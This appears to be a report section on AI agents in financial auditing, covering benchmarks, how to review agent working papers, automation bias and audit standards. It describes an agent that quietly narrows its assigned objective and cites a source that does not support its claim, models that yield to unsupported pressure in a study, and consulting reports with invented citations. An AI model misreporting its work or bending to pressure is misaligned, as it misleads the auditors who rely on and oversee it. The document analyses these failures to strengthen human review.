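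Theodoro and Theodoro call their results exploratory, partly because a check on their scoring system failed in the later round. In an earlier round, most of the agents whose logs they examined had opened a file that revealed the types of planted error, yet the agents still failed to beat the rules. The prices also reflect tax penalties, so they can't show what a missed error would cost in an audit of financial statements.

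There is less evidence about the newest models. Huang and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on working papers, but gave the agents the audit plan, the assessed risks and the procedures to perform. Working from these is much easier than deciding what might be wrong with a finished set of accounts. *Herculean* (2026) compares agents on trading, hedging, market research and auditing, and reports that their competence depends on the kind of work, so results from other financial work are a poor substitute.

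### Matching statements to accounting rules

Financial statements can add up and still break an accounting rule, for example by listing a long-term loan under current liabilities. In *FinRule-Bench*, Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) wrote 16 rules for balance sheets, income statements, cash flow statements and statements of equity. They planted violations in real statements, mostly from 2024 annual reports, and gave four models the relevant rules and a few worked examples.

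| Model | Checks one given rule | Names the one broken rule | Detects that some rule is broken | Lists every broken rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 69% | 79% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 61% | 73% | 26% |
| Llama 3.3 | 69% | 53% | 65% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57% | 56% | 67% | 19% |

The models were much better at noticing that something was wrong than at finding every violation. An auditor who corrected only the violations GPT-4o listed would often leave others in the accounts. With worked examples, accuracy at naming the broken rule was 91% for arithmetic rules but only 18% for rules that involve several records. The test did not cover links between financial statements.

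*FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on real errors from companies' XBRL filings. The 1,102 cases come from automated checks by a data quality committee. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma.

One task was to find tags that did not fit the figures they described, such as a tag for cash and cash equivalents where only cash belonged. Even when allowed up to 20 answers, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, found a wrong tag in only 12% of cases. In another task, the models had to extract a reported figure and calculate what it should have been. The best score was 14%, from Fin-o1-14B, a small model trained for finance. GPT-4o scored 92% at classifying faulty relationships between items, but the prompt already identified the relationship as wrong, and the model had only three types of error to choose from.

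The test conditions partly explain the low scores. About 71% of Fin-o1-14B's answers to the calculation task failed because they were in the wrong format, and the researchers limited every answer to 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Newer models have replaced the main ones in both studies, so the exact scores are weak evidence of what a firm could achieve today.

A more lasting limitation of both tests is that fixed code produced or confirmed the correct answers, so an auditor could apply these particular rules by running the code. A language model would be more useful for questions that require judgement, such as whether a contract gives the customer control of the goods. Code can't supply the correct answers to those questions, so experienced accountants would have to label the test cases, and they would sometimes disagree.

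### When the figures agree but still mislead

In a fraud, management may give a false reason for good results or leave out a fact that would change a reader's mind. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise this. Its cases come from SEC enforcement releases, which describe accounting misconduct that the regulator has acted on. The researchers matched releases about 84 companies with the companies' original filings and any corrected versions they could find.

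| Task | What the model receives | What it must decide | Cases | GPT-5.5's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Source of profit | Original figures, corrected figures and management's explanation | Whether the explanation is right | 34 | 100% |
| Misleading passage | A passage from the company's filing | Whether it misleads | 294 | 4% |
| Type of fraud | A description of the misconduct | Which of five types it belongs to | 295 | 52% |

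The researchers also tested GPT-4.1, two versions of DeepSeek V4 and four versions of Qwen. All eight models scored 97–100% on the source of profit. On misleading passages, they scored between 4% and 25%, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model scored highest.

Neither the 100% nor the 4% is a good measure of skill at detecting fraud, because every explanation in the profit task is wrong and every passage in the narrative task is misleading. Without honest examples, the test can't measure false alarms, so a program that always answered "misleading" would score 100% on both tasks, and a very suspicious model would beat a careful one.

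The profit task also gives the model the corrected figures, which an auditor would not have at the time. In one case, the medical imaging company MQ Associates first reported a 2002 profit of $1.2 million and later corrected it to a loss of $3.7 million. GPT-5.5 rejected management's explanation because the explanation discussed growth between 1997 and 2000. The real cause was that the company had set aside too little for reductions in the amounts it could collect. The model never identified this, but its answer counted as correct.

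The narrative task has the opposite problem, because the model gets only the company's passage. In one passage, the newspaper and television company Tribune attributes a 2% rise in revenue to several parts of its business. The SEC had found that two of Tribune's newspapers inflated their circulation figures, but nothing in the passage reveals this. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered that the passage was not misleading, and an experienced auditor with no other evidence might well have agreed.

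Even some of the correct answers are weak evidence of skill. GPT-5.5 flagged a passage from Premier Financial Bancorp because the passage gave total assets of $62 million but loans of $332 million. The model did not mention the actual fraud, which involved fictitious loans and hidden loan losses. If the figures had agreed, the model might have accepted the text.

GPT-5.5's 52% score for identifying the type of fraud is more informative, since always choosing the most common type would score 37%. But the model is given a description of the misconduct, so this tests how well it classifies a known fraud. Some categories also overlap. In the Tribune case, which involved fictitious newspaper sales, GPT-5.5 chose "revenue timing", whose definition includes fictitious sales. The researchers chose "narrative distortion" because circulation is not itself a revenue figure.

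GPT-6 Astra has since replaced GPT-5.5, but a higher score from a newer model would not fix these problems. A fairer test would pair each fraudulent filing with one that has not had to be corrected, from a similar company in the same year. The model would receive the full accounts and earlier years' figures, but nothing published after the fraud became public. Researchers would also have to hide the company's name, since a model may remember a famous scandal.

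Such a test would still include only discovered frauds, which may be easier to spot than undiscovered ones. Material fraud is also rare, as ledger errors are, so most of a tool's flags would be false unless its false positive rate were very low.

### Testing management's explanations

Besides considering a passage's wording, an auditor can work out what else would have to be true if its explanation were right, then check that against the company's records and outside evidence.

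Suppose the wholesaler's sales rose from £48 million to £50 million, and its annual report attributes the increase to stronger demand. Sales grew by 4%, but trade receivables grew by 15%, from £6.2 million to £7.1 million. At the year end, customers owed the equivalent of 52 days' sales, up from 47. A large customer may have paid late, but invented sales would produce the same pattern, because nobody pays for them.

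If demand grew, the wholesaler should have shipped more goods. The carrier's records show that shipments rose by only 0.8%, and prices and the mix of products hardly changed. The extra shipments explain about £400,000 of the £2 million increase. The other £1.6 million is above materiality, and 40 invented sales of £40,000 each would produce exactly that amount. The auditor would now look for evidence of delivery and payment for the sales that don't match the carrier's records.

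A language model can help by listing every explanation in the annual report and suggesting a test for each, while code does the calculations. The auditor should decide which tests to run, because the model may suggest one that relies on records that management controls. For example, if a wholesaler has recorded false sales, comparing its explanation with its own sales ledger would not expose them.

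This method won't find what management left out. As in other tests for omissions, the auditor has to begin with the evidence. If the board minutes point to a claim over contaminated oil, the auditor can ask the model to find where the accounts mention it. If the model finds nothing, the auditor searches the notes directly and, if the claim isn't there, asks management why.

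## Reviewing the work that AI has produced

When an agent tests an account or searches the minutes, it records the result in a working paper, and an auditor has to decide whether the audit can rely on it. Experienced auditors already review drafts by junior staff, in which a muddled paragraph often shows where the junior struggled. Farrell (2026), in *Your firm's review process runs on a signal AI doesn't send*, argues that AI output looks excellent everywhere, which makes the areas that need scrutiny much harder to find. A reviewer of AI work therefore needs to follow a set order of checks instead of waiting for something to look wrong.

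### Reviewing one working paper

Suppose an agent tests the wholesaler's allowance for bad debts, the amount the accounts deduct from the £7.1 million of trade receivables because some customers won't pay. The auditor told it to test whether the allowance covers the debts that customers may not pay. The agent writes:

> We tested whether the £50,000 allowance covers debts more than 90 days overdue. Receivables of £7.1 million agree with the trial balance. Debts more than 90 days overdue total £640,000, of which customers have since paid £410,000. Harbour Foods owes the other £230,000. It is a long-standing customer and has always paid in full (last year's file, passage 14). We conclude that Harbour will pay, so the allowance is adequate.

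Passage 14 gives only the year Harbour became a customer, so the conclusion has no support. The agent also left out Marlow Catering, which owes £310,000. Marlow's debt was not overdue, but the company became insolvent in January, and its creditors expect to recover 20p in the pound. A customer's insolvency soon after the year end usually confirms that the debt was already doubtful then, so the allowance should cover the likely loss of £248,000.

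The reviewer starts by comparing the agent's objective with the auditor's original instruction, to confirm that the agent did the right task. The agent narrowed "debts that customers may not pay" to debts more than 90 days overdue, so it never tested the other £6.46 million. The comparison shows that the work is incomplete, though it doesn't identify Marlow. A reviewer who read only the agent's objective would miss the problem, because the work matches that objective.

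Next, the reviewer traces the figures and citations to their sources. The figures agree, but the £410,000 comes from a list of receipts that the wholesaler prepared, so the reviewer should check it against the bank statement. The reviewer has to read passage 14, not just confirm that it exists, to see what is wrong with the claim about Harbour. Tracing can't show that Marlow is missing, because the agent wrote nothing about it.

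The reviewer then redoes part of the work independently, and which part they choose affects what they find. If they take the ten largest balances from the ledger and look for payments in January and February, they will see that neither Harbour nor Marlow paid anything in those months, which is a reason to ask about both. Recalculating the age of 20 overdue invoices instead would find nothing wrong.

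To check for omissions, the reviewer compares the full customer list with public insolvency notices and immediately finds Marlow. Code or a language model can make this comparison for all 300 customers.

A reviewer challenges the conclusion by looking for evidence that it is wrong. Suppose Harbour used to pay after 40 days but took 95 days last year. This casts doubt on the conclusion even if Harbour has always paid in full, because past payments don't show that it can pay now. The reviewer would still miss Marlow, because the conclusion being challenged is about Harbour.

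| Check | Unsupported claim about Harbour | Missing loss on Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the task | Misses it | Shows that most debts are untested |
| Trace figures and citations | Catches it if the reviewer reads passage 14 | Misses it |
| Redo part of the work | Raises a question if the part covers all large debts | Raises a question if the part covers all large debts |
| Look for what is missing | Misses it | Catches it |
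| Challenge the conclusion | Catches it | Misses it |

Finally, the reviewer decides whether to accept the work, correct it or repeat it. An auditor can correct the claim about Harbour by getting better evidence and, if necessary, asking for a larger allowance. Adding Marlow's debt by hand would not be enough, because the test may have missed other bad debts under the narrowed objective. The agent should repeat the test with the original objective, and the reviewer should check whether other working papers from the same prompt have the same fault. If the agent narrows the objective again, a person should do the test.

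If Harbour pays nothing, the two losses come to £478,000 against an allowance of £50,000. The £428,000 shortfall is below the £1.5 million materiality threshold, but the auditor has to add it to the other misstatements.

### How much to review

Few firms could afford all these checks on every working paper. The FRC bases the extent of review on the risk that remains after design, testing and training, on how far a review can reduce that risk, and on the harm to the audit if an error gets through. A firm can put rough numbers on this:

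faults that remain = tool's fault rate × share of faults that reviewers miss

Suppose certification showed that 8% of an agent's working papers on receivables contain a serious fault. The acceptable rates below are illustrative judgements:

| Use of the working paper | Acceptable rate of remaining faults | Share that reviewers must catch |
|---|---:|---:|
| Suggesting questions to ask the client | 4% | 50% |
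| One of several tests of receivables | 2% | 75% |
| Main evidence for a large balance | 0.4% | 95% |

A careful reading might catch half of the faults, but catching 95% could require the reviewer to redo most of the test. The firm might do better to improve the agent. If the agent's fault rate fell to 0.8%, reviewers would need to catch only half of the faults to meet even the strictest limit.

The firm can plant faults in working papers and measure how many the reviewers catch. As with tools, reviewers would need to catch all of 59 planted faults to show with 95% confidence that they meet the 95% requirement. Reviewers in the test should have the same time and expertise as those on real audits. The FRC says some uses of AI need a specialist reviewer.

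Reviewers can also become less careful as an agent improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who argue that careful review becomes more expensive to motivate as errors become rarer. If one working paper in 200 is faulty, a reviewer who reads 50 has a 78% chance of seeing no faults, and may reasonably start to doubt that the reading is useful. Planted faults help here too, because they give reviewers something to find. The firm must remove them before the working papers enter the audit file.

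### When auditors distrust AI

The best-known experiment on auditors found that they relied too little on AI. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested how auditors respond when their own firm's AI contradicts management. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, 170 senior associates from the four largest firms, with about four years' experience on average, each reviewed a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million, and each participant recommended an adjustment.

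Some participants learned that the firm's evidence came from human valuation specialists, and others that it came from an AI system. The evidence and the description of its reliability were the same for both groups. The researchers also varied whether the bank had valued the property behind its loans by applying market data uniformly or by relying on its loan officers' judgement.

| Bank's method | Average adjustment when the evidence came from people | Average adjustment when it came from AI |
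|---|---:|---:|
| Uniform use of market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Loan officers' judgement | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's method looked objective, auditors who received evidence from AI proposed adjustments 43% smaller than auditors who received it from humans. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance when the method was visibly subjective. But the objective-looking method was also open to bias, because the bank had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices. So distrust of the AI made auditors more willing to accept a figure that management may have slanted.

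The 170 participants exclude 29 who answered questions about the case details incorrectly. When all 199 were included, the difference between the two methods was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the participants had used AI on an audit, so auditors who work with it every day may react differently.

Some later work suggests that the kind of AI matters. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford had experienced auditors assess the value of a patent and found that they were more willing to rely on advice from algorithms that learn (Gies Business, 2025).

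Professional pride may also make auditors reluctant to use AI's advice. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), researchers argue that experienced auditors may see advice based heavily on AI as a sign that their expertise is becoming obsolete, and discount it to protect themselves. In *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice*, Moone (2026) describes research on countering this reaction by affirming auditors' sense of their own worth. If this explanation is right, showing these auditors better accuracy figures won't be enough to persuade them to use the advice.

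### When reviewers trust AI too much

Automation bias produces two kinds of error, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and omission. A reviewer who accepts the claim about Harbour makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, while one who misses Marlow because the tool didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task close to checking audit data. They asked 2,784 American adults to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the ten suggested figures and varied whether the first three were right, whether participants who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

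Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more of the wrong figures. The bonus had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than anything else the researchers measured, and sceptics caught more errors. An audit firm could check its own review screen, because reviewers have a reason to accept an answer if accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a form. The firm could also let reviewers reject an answer and have someone else correct it.

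The participants were not auditors and would not have to sign an audit opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Auditors' legal and professional responsibilities may make them more careful, but expertise alone doesn't guarantee care. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment with teachers, published under a title about why experts miss AI's errors. There is still less direct evidence that practising auditors rely too much on AI than that they distrust it.

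Auditors probably distrust AI in some situations and rely on it too much in others. Distrust seems more likely when the AI's output contradicts management, the auditor has another plausible figure to use, and the tool is unfamiliar or threatening. Over-reliance seems more likely when the AI reports no problem, checking takes effort, and the tool has usually been right. The same auditor could do both on the same day. Both can also leave an error in management's figure uncorrected, because the auditor either ignores the AI's warning or accepts its clean result.

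### Forming a view first

A reviewer who reads the agent's answer first tends to judge everything afterwards against it. The FRC suggests that reviewers may form their own view to compare with the output, for example by identifying the main risks themselves. *Trusting the Tool* reports that asking people to decide before they see an AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance.

For the bad-debt test, the reviewer could first spend ten minutes writing down an expected allowance and the evidence it should rest on. If those notes include "ask about insolvent customers", the reviewer can easily see when the agent has left them out. In ICAEW's *Testing Gen AI platforms*, one of three chatbots judged an audit low risk even though the company had a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff. It also assumed that a long relationship with the auditor meant lower risk. A reviewer who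 had already listed the company's risks would have been well placed to notice these problems.

An explanation from the AI is a weaker safeguard. Explanations can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it mainly when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem. A link to passage 14 is useful because the reviewer can open it in a minute, whereas three fluent paragraphs about Harbour's reputation would add claims without giving the reviewer a way to check them.

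*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can take scarce time, become a formality, or make people more attached to a mistaken first view. A firm could require the written view only for important judgements. When the reviewer and the agent disagree, the reviewer should recheck both answers, since the agent may have found something the reviewer overlooked.

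### Asking a model to check

The quickest way to challenge an agent is to tell it that its answer looks wrong. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tests the effect of doing this. Nine models estimated balances, such as bad debts, for a fictional manufacturer. In the bad-debt case, management had recorded $850,000 and the audit team expected $1.95 million. Documents supported only half of management's explanation for the gap, so the right answer was $1.4 million. Across six such cases, the models reached the figure supported by the documents in 371 of 432 attempts.

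Wang then told the models that someone disagreed with the estimate, without giving them any new evidence. The six GPT-6 and Claude models raised the estimate in 25% of trials when the partner in charge of the audit called it too low, in 19% when a colleague did, and in 4% when Wang only asked them to confirm or revise it. When the partner objected, the rate ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 50% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

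The same six models were much harder to push towards management's figure. They lowered the estimate in only 10 of 538 trials when the partner or colleague called it too high, and never when the client's finance chief did. Some models that firms can run on their own computers were easier to push. Gemma 4 31B lowered its estimate in all 38 trials in which the partner asked it to.

If a reviewer says that the wholesaler's allowance looks too low and the agent agrees, the agreement is not evidence. The reviewer would do better to ask the agent to list the evidence for and against Harbour paying, with a source for each item, and then open the sources.

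A second model can take over some of the checking. It can open every citation in hundreds of working papers and would probably catch the claim about passage 14. The FRC suggests using the second model's review to request a rewrite, reject the output or refer it to a person. Automatic rewrites are risky if the first model changes its answers in response to unsupported objections. All the objections in Wang's study came from people, so a model may change its answers more or less often when the objections come from another model.

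The second model should receive the auditor's original instruction and the source documents, not just the first model's account of them. It could also commit to its own answer before it sees the first model's answer. *Trusting the Tool* tests this method on language models that look for security flaws in software.

But a second model can't supply evidence that neither model has, such as the missing side letter in the earlier contract example. Suppose 8% of working papers are faulty. If the second model catches 80% of the faults, 1.6% of the papers remain faulty. If half of the faults come from missing documents, and the model catches none of those but 80% of the others, 4.8% remain faulty. A person who phones the credit controller might learn about Marlow in five minutes.

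### Deloitte's invented references

In 2025 Deloitte Australia delivered a consulting report, not an audit, to the federal employment department on the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The A$440,000 (about US$290,000) report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, spotted the false references after publication. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a language model, and refunded part of the fee.

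Tracing each reference to its source would have caught these errors before the client saw them, and it requires no special knowledge of AI. The review failed, but the case doesn't show whether Deloitte's reviewers skipped this check or did it badly.

Other reports had similar faults. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian province that attached real researchers' names to studies that don't exist. KPMG withdrew a report on agentic AI after the detection company GPTZero examined its citations, according to *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026). None of these reports was an audit, and audit files go through different reviews, so we can't tell from them how often such errors survive in audits. But an invented reference is about the easiest AI error to catch, and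 firms that missed it in published work can't assume they will catch a subtler one in a private audit file.

### Can AI check itself?

*The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself* (Germer, 2026) uses failures at large firms to support its claim, and Accounting Today's *AI cannot audit itself, and the profession knows why* sets out the full argument. An auditor must be independent of the company, have access to its records, and apply a standard set by somebody else. But AI developers define reliability themselves, train the model to meet that definition, test it, and publish the results. The article concludes that auditors should treat an AI's statements about its own reliability like management's claims, which need independent evidence.

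That conclusion is sound, but some of the support for it is weak. Accounting Today's *The AI Pecora moment* quotes a chatbot saying that the user can't fully verify its reliability, and adds that systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave similar answers when questioned. By the article's own rule, these answers are not evidence either.

The magazine published a reader's reply, *'AI cannot audit itself' — a response* (Davis, 2026), and later contributors looked for the safeguard in the audit itself. Schindler (2026) argues in *The most useful question about AI in audit* that an audit stays defensible if the auditor knows which answers to hand back to a person. Gaetano (2026) reports in *False info, real problems* that accountants tend to see controlling invented information as primarily a matter of governance, with human review essential. Rapps (2026) expects in *How skepticism toward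 AI may improve audit quality* that the profession's doubts about AI will lead to more transparency throughout the audit.

The case for using AI to review AI's work is stronger if the audit firm, which did not train the model, has certified the tool on cases with known answers. A second model's review is useful to the extent that it catches planted errors, regardless of either model's self-assessment. So AI can check AI's work, but it can't certify that the check is good enough. The firms still have a conflict of interest, because they choose, test and profit from their own tools. An outside test of their certification results would address this better than another internal review.

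### Can juniors learn to review work they no longer do?

To review the bad-debt working paper, an auditor has to know that a debt can go bad before it falls due. Many auditors learned such things by testing receivables in their first years, the kind of work firms are now giving to agents. The Trusted Professional reported that in December 2025 George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, warned that AI could erode auditors' judgement and scepticism, and that firms might have to rethink how juniors build basic skills. Accounting Today's *The AI revolution in accounting is real* asks who will be able to lead an audit if juniors only supervise autonomous systems.

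AI improves what beginners produce. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* describes a study in which novices with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it. Experienced auditors with AI did best, which suggests that expertise still helped. But the study did not measure what the novices had learned or whether they could spot the AI's mistakes.

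The work on learning is less encouraging. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office tasks in which people given fluent AI help felt that they understood the material but learned the least. A junior auditor in that position wouldn't know that anything was missing. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters predict that automation will reduce auditors' motivation and worsen their judgement on a later task. They designed two experiments to test this prediction, which has not yet been confirmed.

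Juniors can probably learn to review without doing as much routine testing as earlier generations, if they do some of it and get feedback. Routine testing is a slow way to learn about errors. If one invoice in 200 is wrong, a junior who tests 1,000 sees about five errors. A training set of 60 working papers could contain 30 faults, and the junior could see the answer after each paper. The junior should first do each kind of test by hand on real records, because someone who has never searched a bank statement for a missing payment may not think to ask for the statement.

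A firm could find out whether training on planted faults works by training some juniors mainly that way and others mainly on manual testing, then having both groups review the same working papers without AI. The papers should contain kinds of faults that neither group met in training, because otherwise the firm would learn only that juniors can recognise faults they have already been shown.

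## Documenting the work and meeting auditing standards

When a reviewer accepts an agent's working paper, the audit file has to show why. An inspector may open that file a year or more later, after the team has moved on to other clients and the vendor has withdrawn the model.

### Who answers for the audit

Suppose the wholesaler's auditor had signed the opinion without noticing that Marlow Catering was insolvent. The engagement partner and the firm would both be accountable for the mistake, even if the agent had made it. AS 1201, the PCAOB's standard on supervision, defines the engagement partner as "the member of the engagement team with primary responsibility for the audit", and the PCAOB's *QC 1000 Questions and Answers* (2026) repeats this definition. The UK equivalent is the Responsible Individual. According to PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI*, the FRC said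 that these individuals and their firms remain accountable for audit quality whatever technology they use. Kingsley Napley's *Navigating Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, adds that this holds however autonomous the tool becomes.

A tool can't replace the auditor because it has no licence that can be revoked and owes no duty to the investors who rely on the opinion. The tool's vendor can be sued, but it has not examined the client's accounts. In the United States, only a firm registered with the PCAOB may issue an audit report on a listed company. If a defective tool causes a mistake, the firm might recover money from the vendor under their contract, but it would still be responsible for the opinion.

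The firm is responsible for the tool's certification, the instructions and the training, because a partner can't test a language model on hundreds of seeded errors. The partner is responsible for knowing whether the tool suits the client and whether the team followed up on the tool's findings. A fault in the receivables agent that certification should have caught is mainly the firm's failure. The partner bears more of the responsibility if a team uses the sales tool to audit a builder, because the tool's certification excludes builders.

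### What the standards require

The American and international standards cover the same ground, but they differ in how much they say about technology.

| Subject | PCAOB | International | Mention of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and supervision | AS 1000, AS 1201 | ISA 220 | Only ISA 220, which covers technological resources and automation bias |
| Documentation | AS 1215 | ISA 230 | Both allow electronic files but otherwise use general wording |
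| Evidence | AS 1105 | ISA 500 | AS 1105 covers electronic information in detail, ISA 500 much less |
| Quality control | QC 1000 | ISQM 1 | Both cover technological resources |

AS 1201 requires the partner to make sure that team members know the objectives of their work and that someone reviews whether they met them. The amount of supervision depends partly on the risk and on each person's knowledge and skill. An agent is not a team member, so the natural reading is that the partner supervises the auditor who ran it. In the bad-debt test, the partner would check whether the figures were right and whether the auditor noticed that the agent had narrowed its objective.

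AS 1215 and ISA 230 set nearly the same test for documentation. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand what the team did, found and concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. AU-C 230, the equivalent for private companies in the United States, has a similar test. An article for CalCPA, California's society of accountants, points out that the note "AI tool was used" does not meet it.

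Deadlines matter more with AI because some of the records may be on a vendor's computers. The PCAOB gives auditors 14 days after they release the report to complete the file, which they must keep for seven years. They can add to it later but not delete anything. The international standards ordinarily allow 60 days and require auditors to keep the file for at least five years. Suppose a vendor deletes its logs after 30 days. If the team runs a test in November and finishes the file in March, the test's log will be gone unless someone exported it.

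The evidence standards apply the same criteria to an AI tool's output as to any other evidence. According to CalCPA's article, an AI-generated exception report or a dashboard with no warnings is not enough evidence on its own. For US-listed companies, AS 1105 and AS 2301 also contain the rules on external information and flagged items described earlier.

QC 1000 and ISQM 1 apply to the whole firm. QC 1000 requires technological resources to have the capacity, integrity, resiliency, availability, reliability and security that the firm's work needs. PCAOB staff say integrity and reliability may matter more than the other four for AI tools used on audits. The staff also let a firm use one set of policies for a group of similar tools.

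### The status of QC 1000 and ISA 500

QC 1000 takes effect on 15 December 2026. The SEC approved it in September 2024, but the PCAOB (2025) postponed it for a year to give firms more time. The PCAOB (2026) amended it in September 2026, and the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*. Firms must evaluate their quality control every year, on a date they can now choose, and report the result to the PCAOB within 60 days.

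Under one amendment that particularly affects AI tools, a firm that finds a deficiency on one audit now has to look for similar ones on other audits only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to insufficient evidence or a wrong conclusion. An agent that narrows its objective could easily cause such a deficiency on every audit that uses it, so the firm would have to check them all. A missing version number on one file probably would not require a search.

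The other amendment reduces how long firms must keep quality control records from seven years to five, but they must still keep audit files for seven. Suppose an audit file refers to a central record for proof that version 3.2 of a tool worked. If the firm deletes that record after five years, nobody will be able to check the proof during the audit file's last two years. A firm can avoid this by keeping the record for as long as any audit file depends on it.

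Internationally, the current ISA 500 still applies. In August 2026 the IAASB proposed revisions to it and to the standards on risk responses and analytical procedures. *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (IAASB, 2026) includes a new definition of audit evidence for a digital environment and places more emphasis on each procedure's purpose. Comments are due by 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's work plan (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final standards.

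The IAASB is also writing four guides on how its quality management standards apply to AI-enabled tools. It published the first in November 2026, according to ISCA's *International News*. The guides don't add requirements.

### What belongs on the audit file

The FRC's June 2025 documentation guidance divides the records on AI tools between the firm's central files and the file for each audit. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more the firm can document centrally. A tool that a team builds or adapts for one client needs more explanation on that client's file.

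| Keep centrally | Put on the audit file |
|---|---|
| What the tool does and the technology behind it | A brief description and the purpose on this audit |
| When teams may use it | Why this client and its data meet those criteria |
| Why the firm chose the model, where training and test data came from, and why it may use them | The client data and prompts that the team entered |
| Certification tests and the dates when the firm approved and retired each version | The version used and evidence of its approval |
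| Training, and how the tool's results can be explained | Any changes to the settings, and how the team used the output |

Some items can be documented centrally by the firm instead of in the team's file. For example, if the firm's software blocks every version except the latest approved one, the firm can document that control centrally, and the team does not need to record the version number. However, omitting the number saves little time, and including it makes the file easier to understand later.

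The PCAOB staff's answers suggest that a single test of such an automated control may be enough if the firm has tested its general IT controls and found that they worked throughout the period. If the control has several outcomes, the firm would generally keep evidence of each. For a version lock, this could be one record of the software opening the approved version and one of it refusing an old version. The answers apply to the firm's own quality controls, so an auditor can't use them to justify testing only one receivable.

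When a firm buys a tool, the FRC expects it to record how using the tool meets auditing and ethical standards, which versions the vendor supports, and how and when the vendor will update it. If the tool uses a neural network, the FRC accepts an approximate explanation of which inputs most affected a result, and the firm does not have to explain how the network works internally. For a flagged journal entry, those inputs might be its amount and the time someone posted it.

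The FRC also warns against documenting too much, since this takes time away from the audit. If a team uses a language model to research the client's industry and checks every statement against the cited source, it may need to document less about the model. Tools that don't perform audit procedures, such as a chatbot that answers questions about the firm's methodology, may not need to appear in the audit file. The exception is when an experienced auditor would need to know about the tool to understand the basis for the report or a significant matter in the audit.

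### A model file entry

The entry below records the wholesaler's bad-debt test after the agent has repeated it with the right objective. The details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Test whether the £50,000 allowance covers the debts that customers may not pay at 31 December. |
| Tool and version | Receivables agent 3.2, using the model version that the firm approved on 26 January. Certification record R-14. |
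| Suitability | Ordinary trade debts in one currency. Meets all the criteria in R-14. |
| Data | Ledger of 300 customers, £7,100,000, agreed to the trial balance. Bank statements for January and February, received directly from the bank. Public insolvency notices to 20 February. |
| Instructions and settings | Standard prompts, with the purpose above entered word for word. Default settings. |
| Runs | Two. On 10 February the agent tested only debts more than 90 days overdue, so the reviewer rejected the result. On 20 February it tested all debts. |
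| Output | Flagged Marlow Catering (£310,000, insolvent) and Harbour Foods (£230,000, nothing paid since the year end). Did not flag the other 298 customers. |
| Follow-up | Marlow's administrator expects to pay 20p in the pound, a loss of £248,000. Harbour's latest accounts show that it can't pay, a loss of £230,000. Traced payments from the ten largest other customers and 30 random ones to the bank statements. All 40 had paid in full. |
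| People | AB ran the test on 20 February. CD reviewed it on 24 February, opened every citation and compared the customer list with the insolvency notices. |
| Conclusion | The allowance is £428,000 too low. Asked management to correct it, and added it to the list of misstatements. |

The follow-up is the most important part because it shows that the conclusion is based on evidence from outside the agent. An inspector who has never used the tool could check the £248,000 against the administrator's letter. The entry for the unflagged customers is also useful, because the fact that the agent did not flag 298 customers is weak evidence that they will pay.

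Auditors should also document whether the tool flagged the wrong items. In the FRC's example about a fictional retailer, an AI tool flags journal entries because their amounts are unusual for their description and time of posting. The team finds that the amounts are correct. This suggests that the entries the tool treated as normal might be the unusual ones, so the team examines those too and finds that they are genuine transactions with the wrong description. The team then records why it thinks the problem affects only those entries. If it had recorded only that the flagged entries were correct, it would have left out the more useful finding that other entries were wrongly described.

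### How much of an agent's log to keep

KPMG's trial system logs every interaction down to the character. If an agent system calls a language model 2,000 times during an audit and each call involves 5,000 words, the log contains 10 million words. Storing the log is cheap, but nobody will read it, so an unindexed log does not meet the documentation test by itself.

A firm can keep the full log in an archive and put a short extract on the audit file. The extract should contain the auditor's instruction, the orchestrator's plan and any changes to it, a list of documents the agent opened, the results that support each conclusion, failed steps, and people's decisions at control points. It should also include any flags the agent discarded, with the reasons. The model's own account of its reasoning is less valuable because it may not be accurate.

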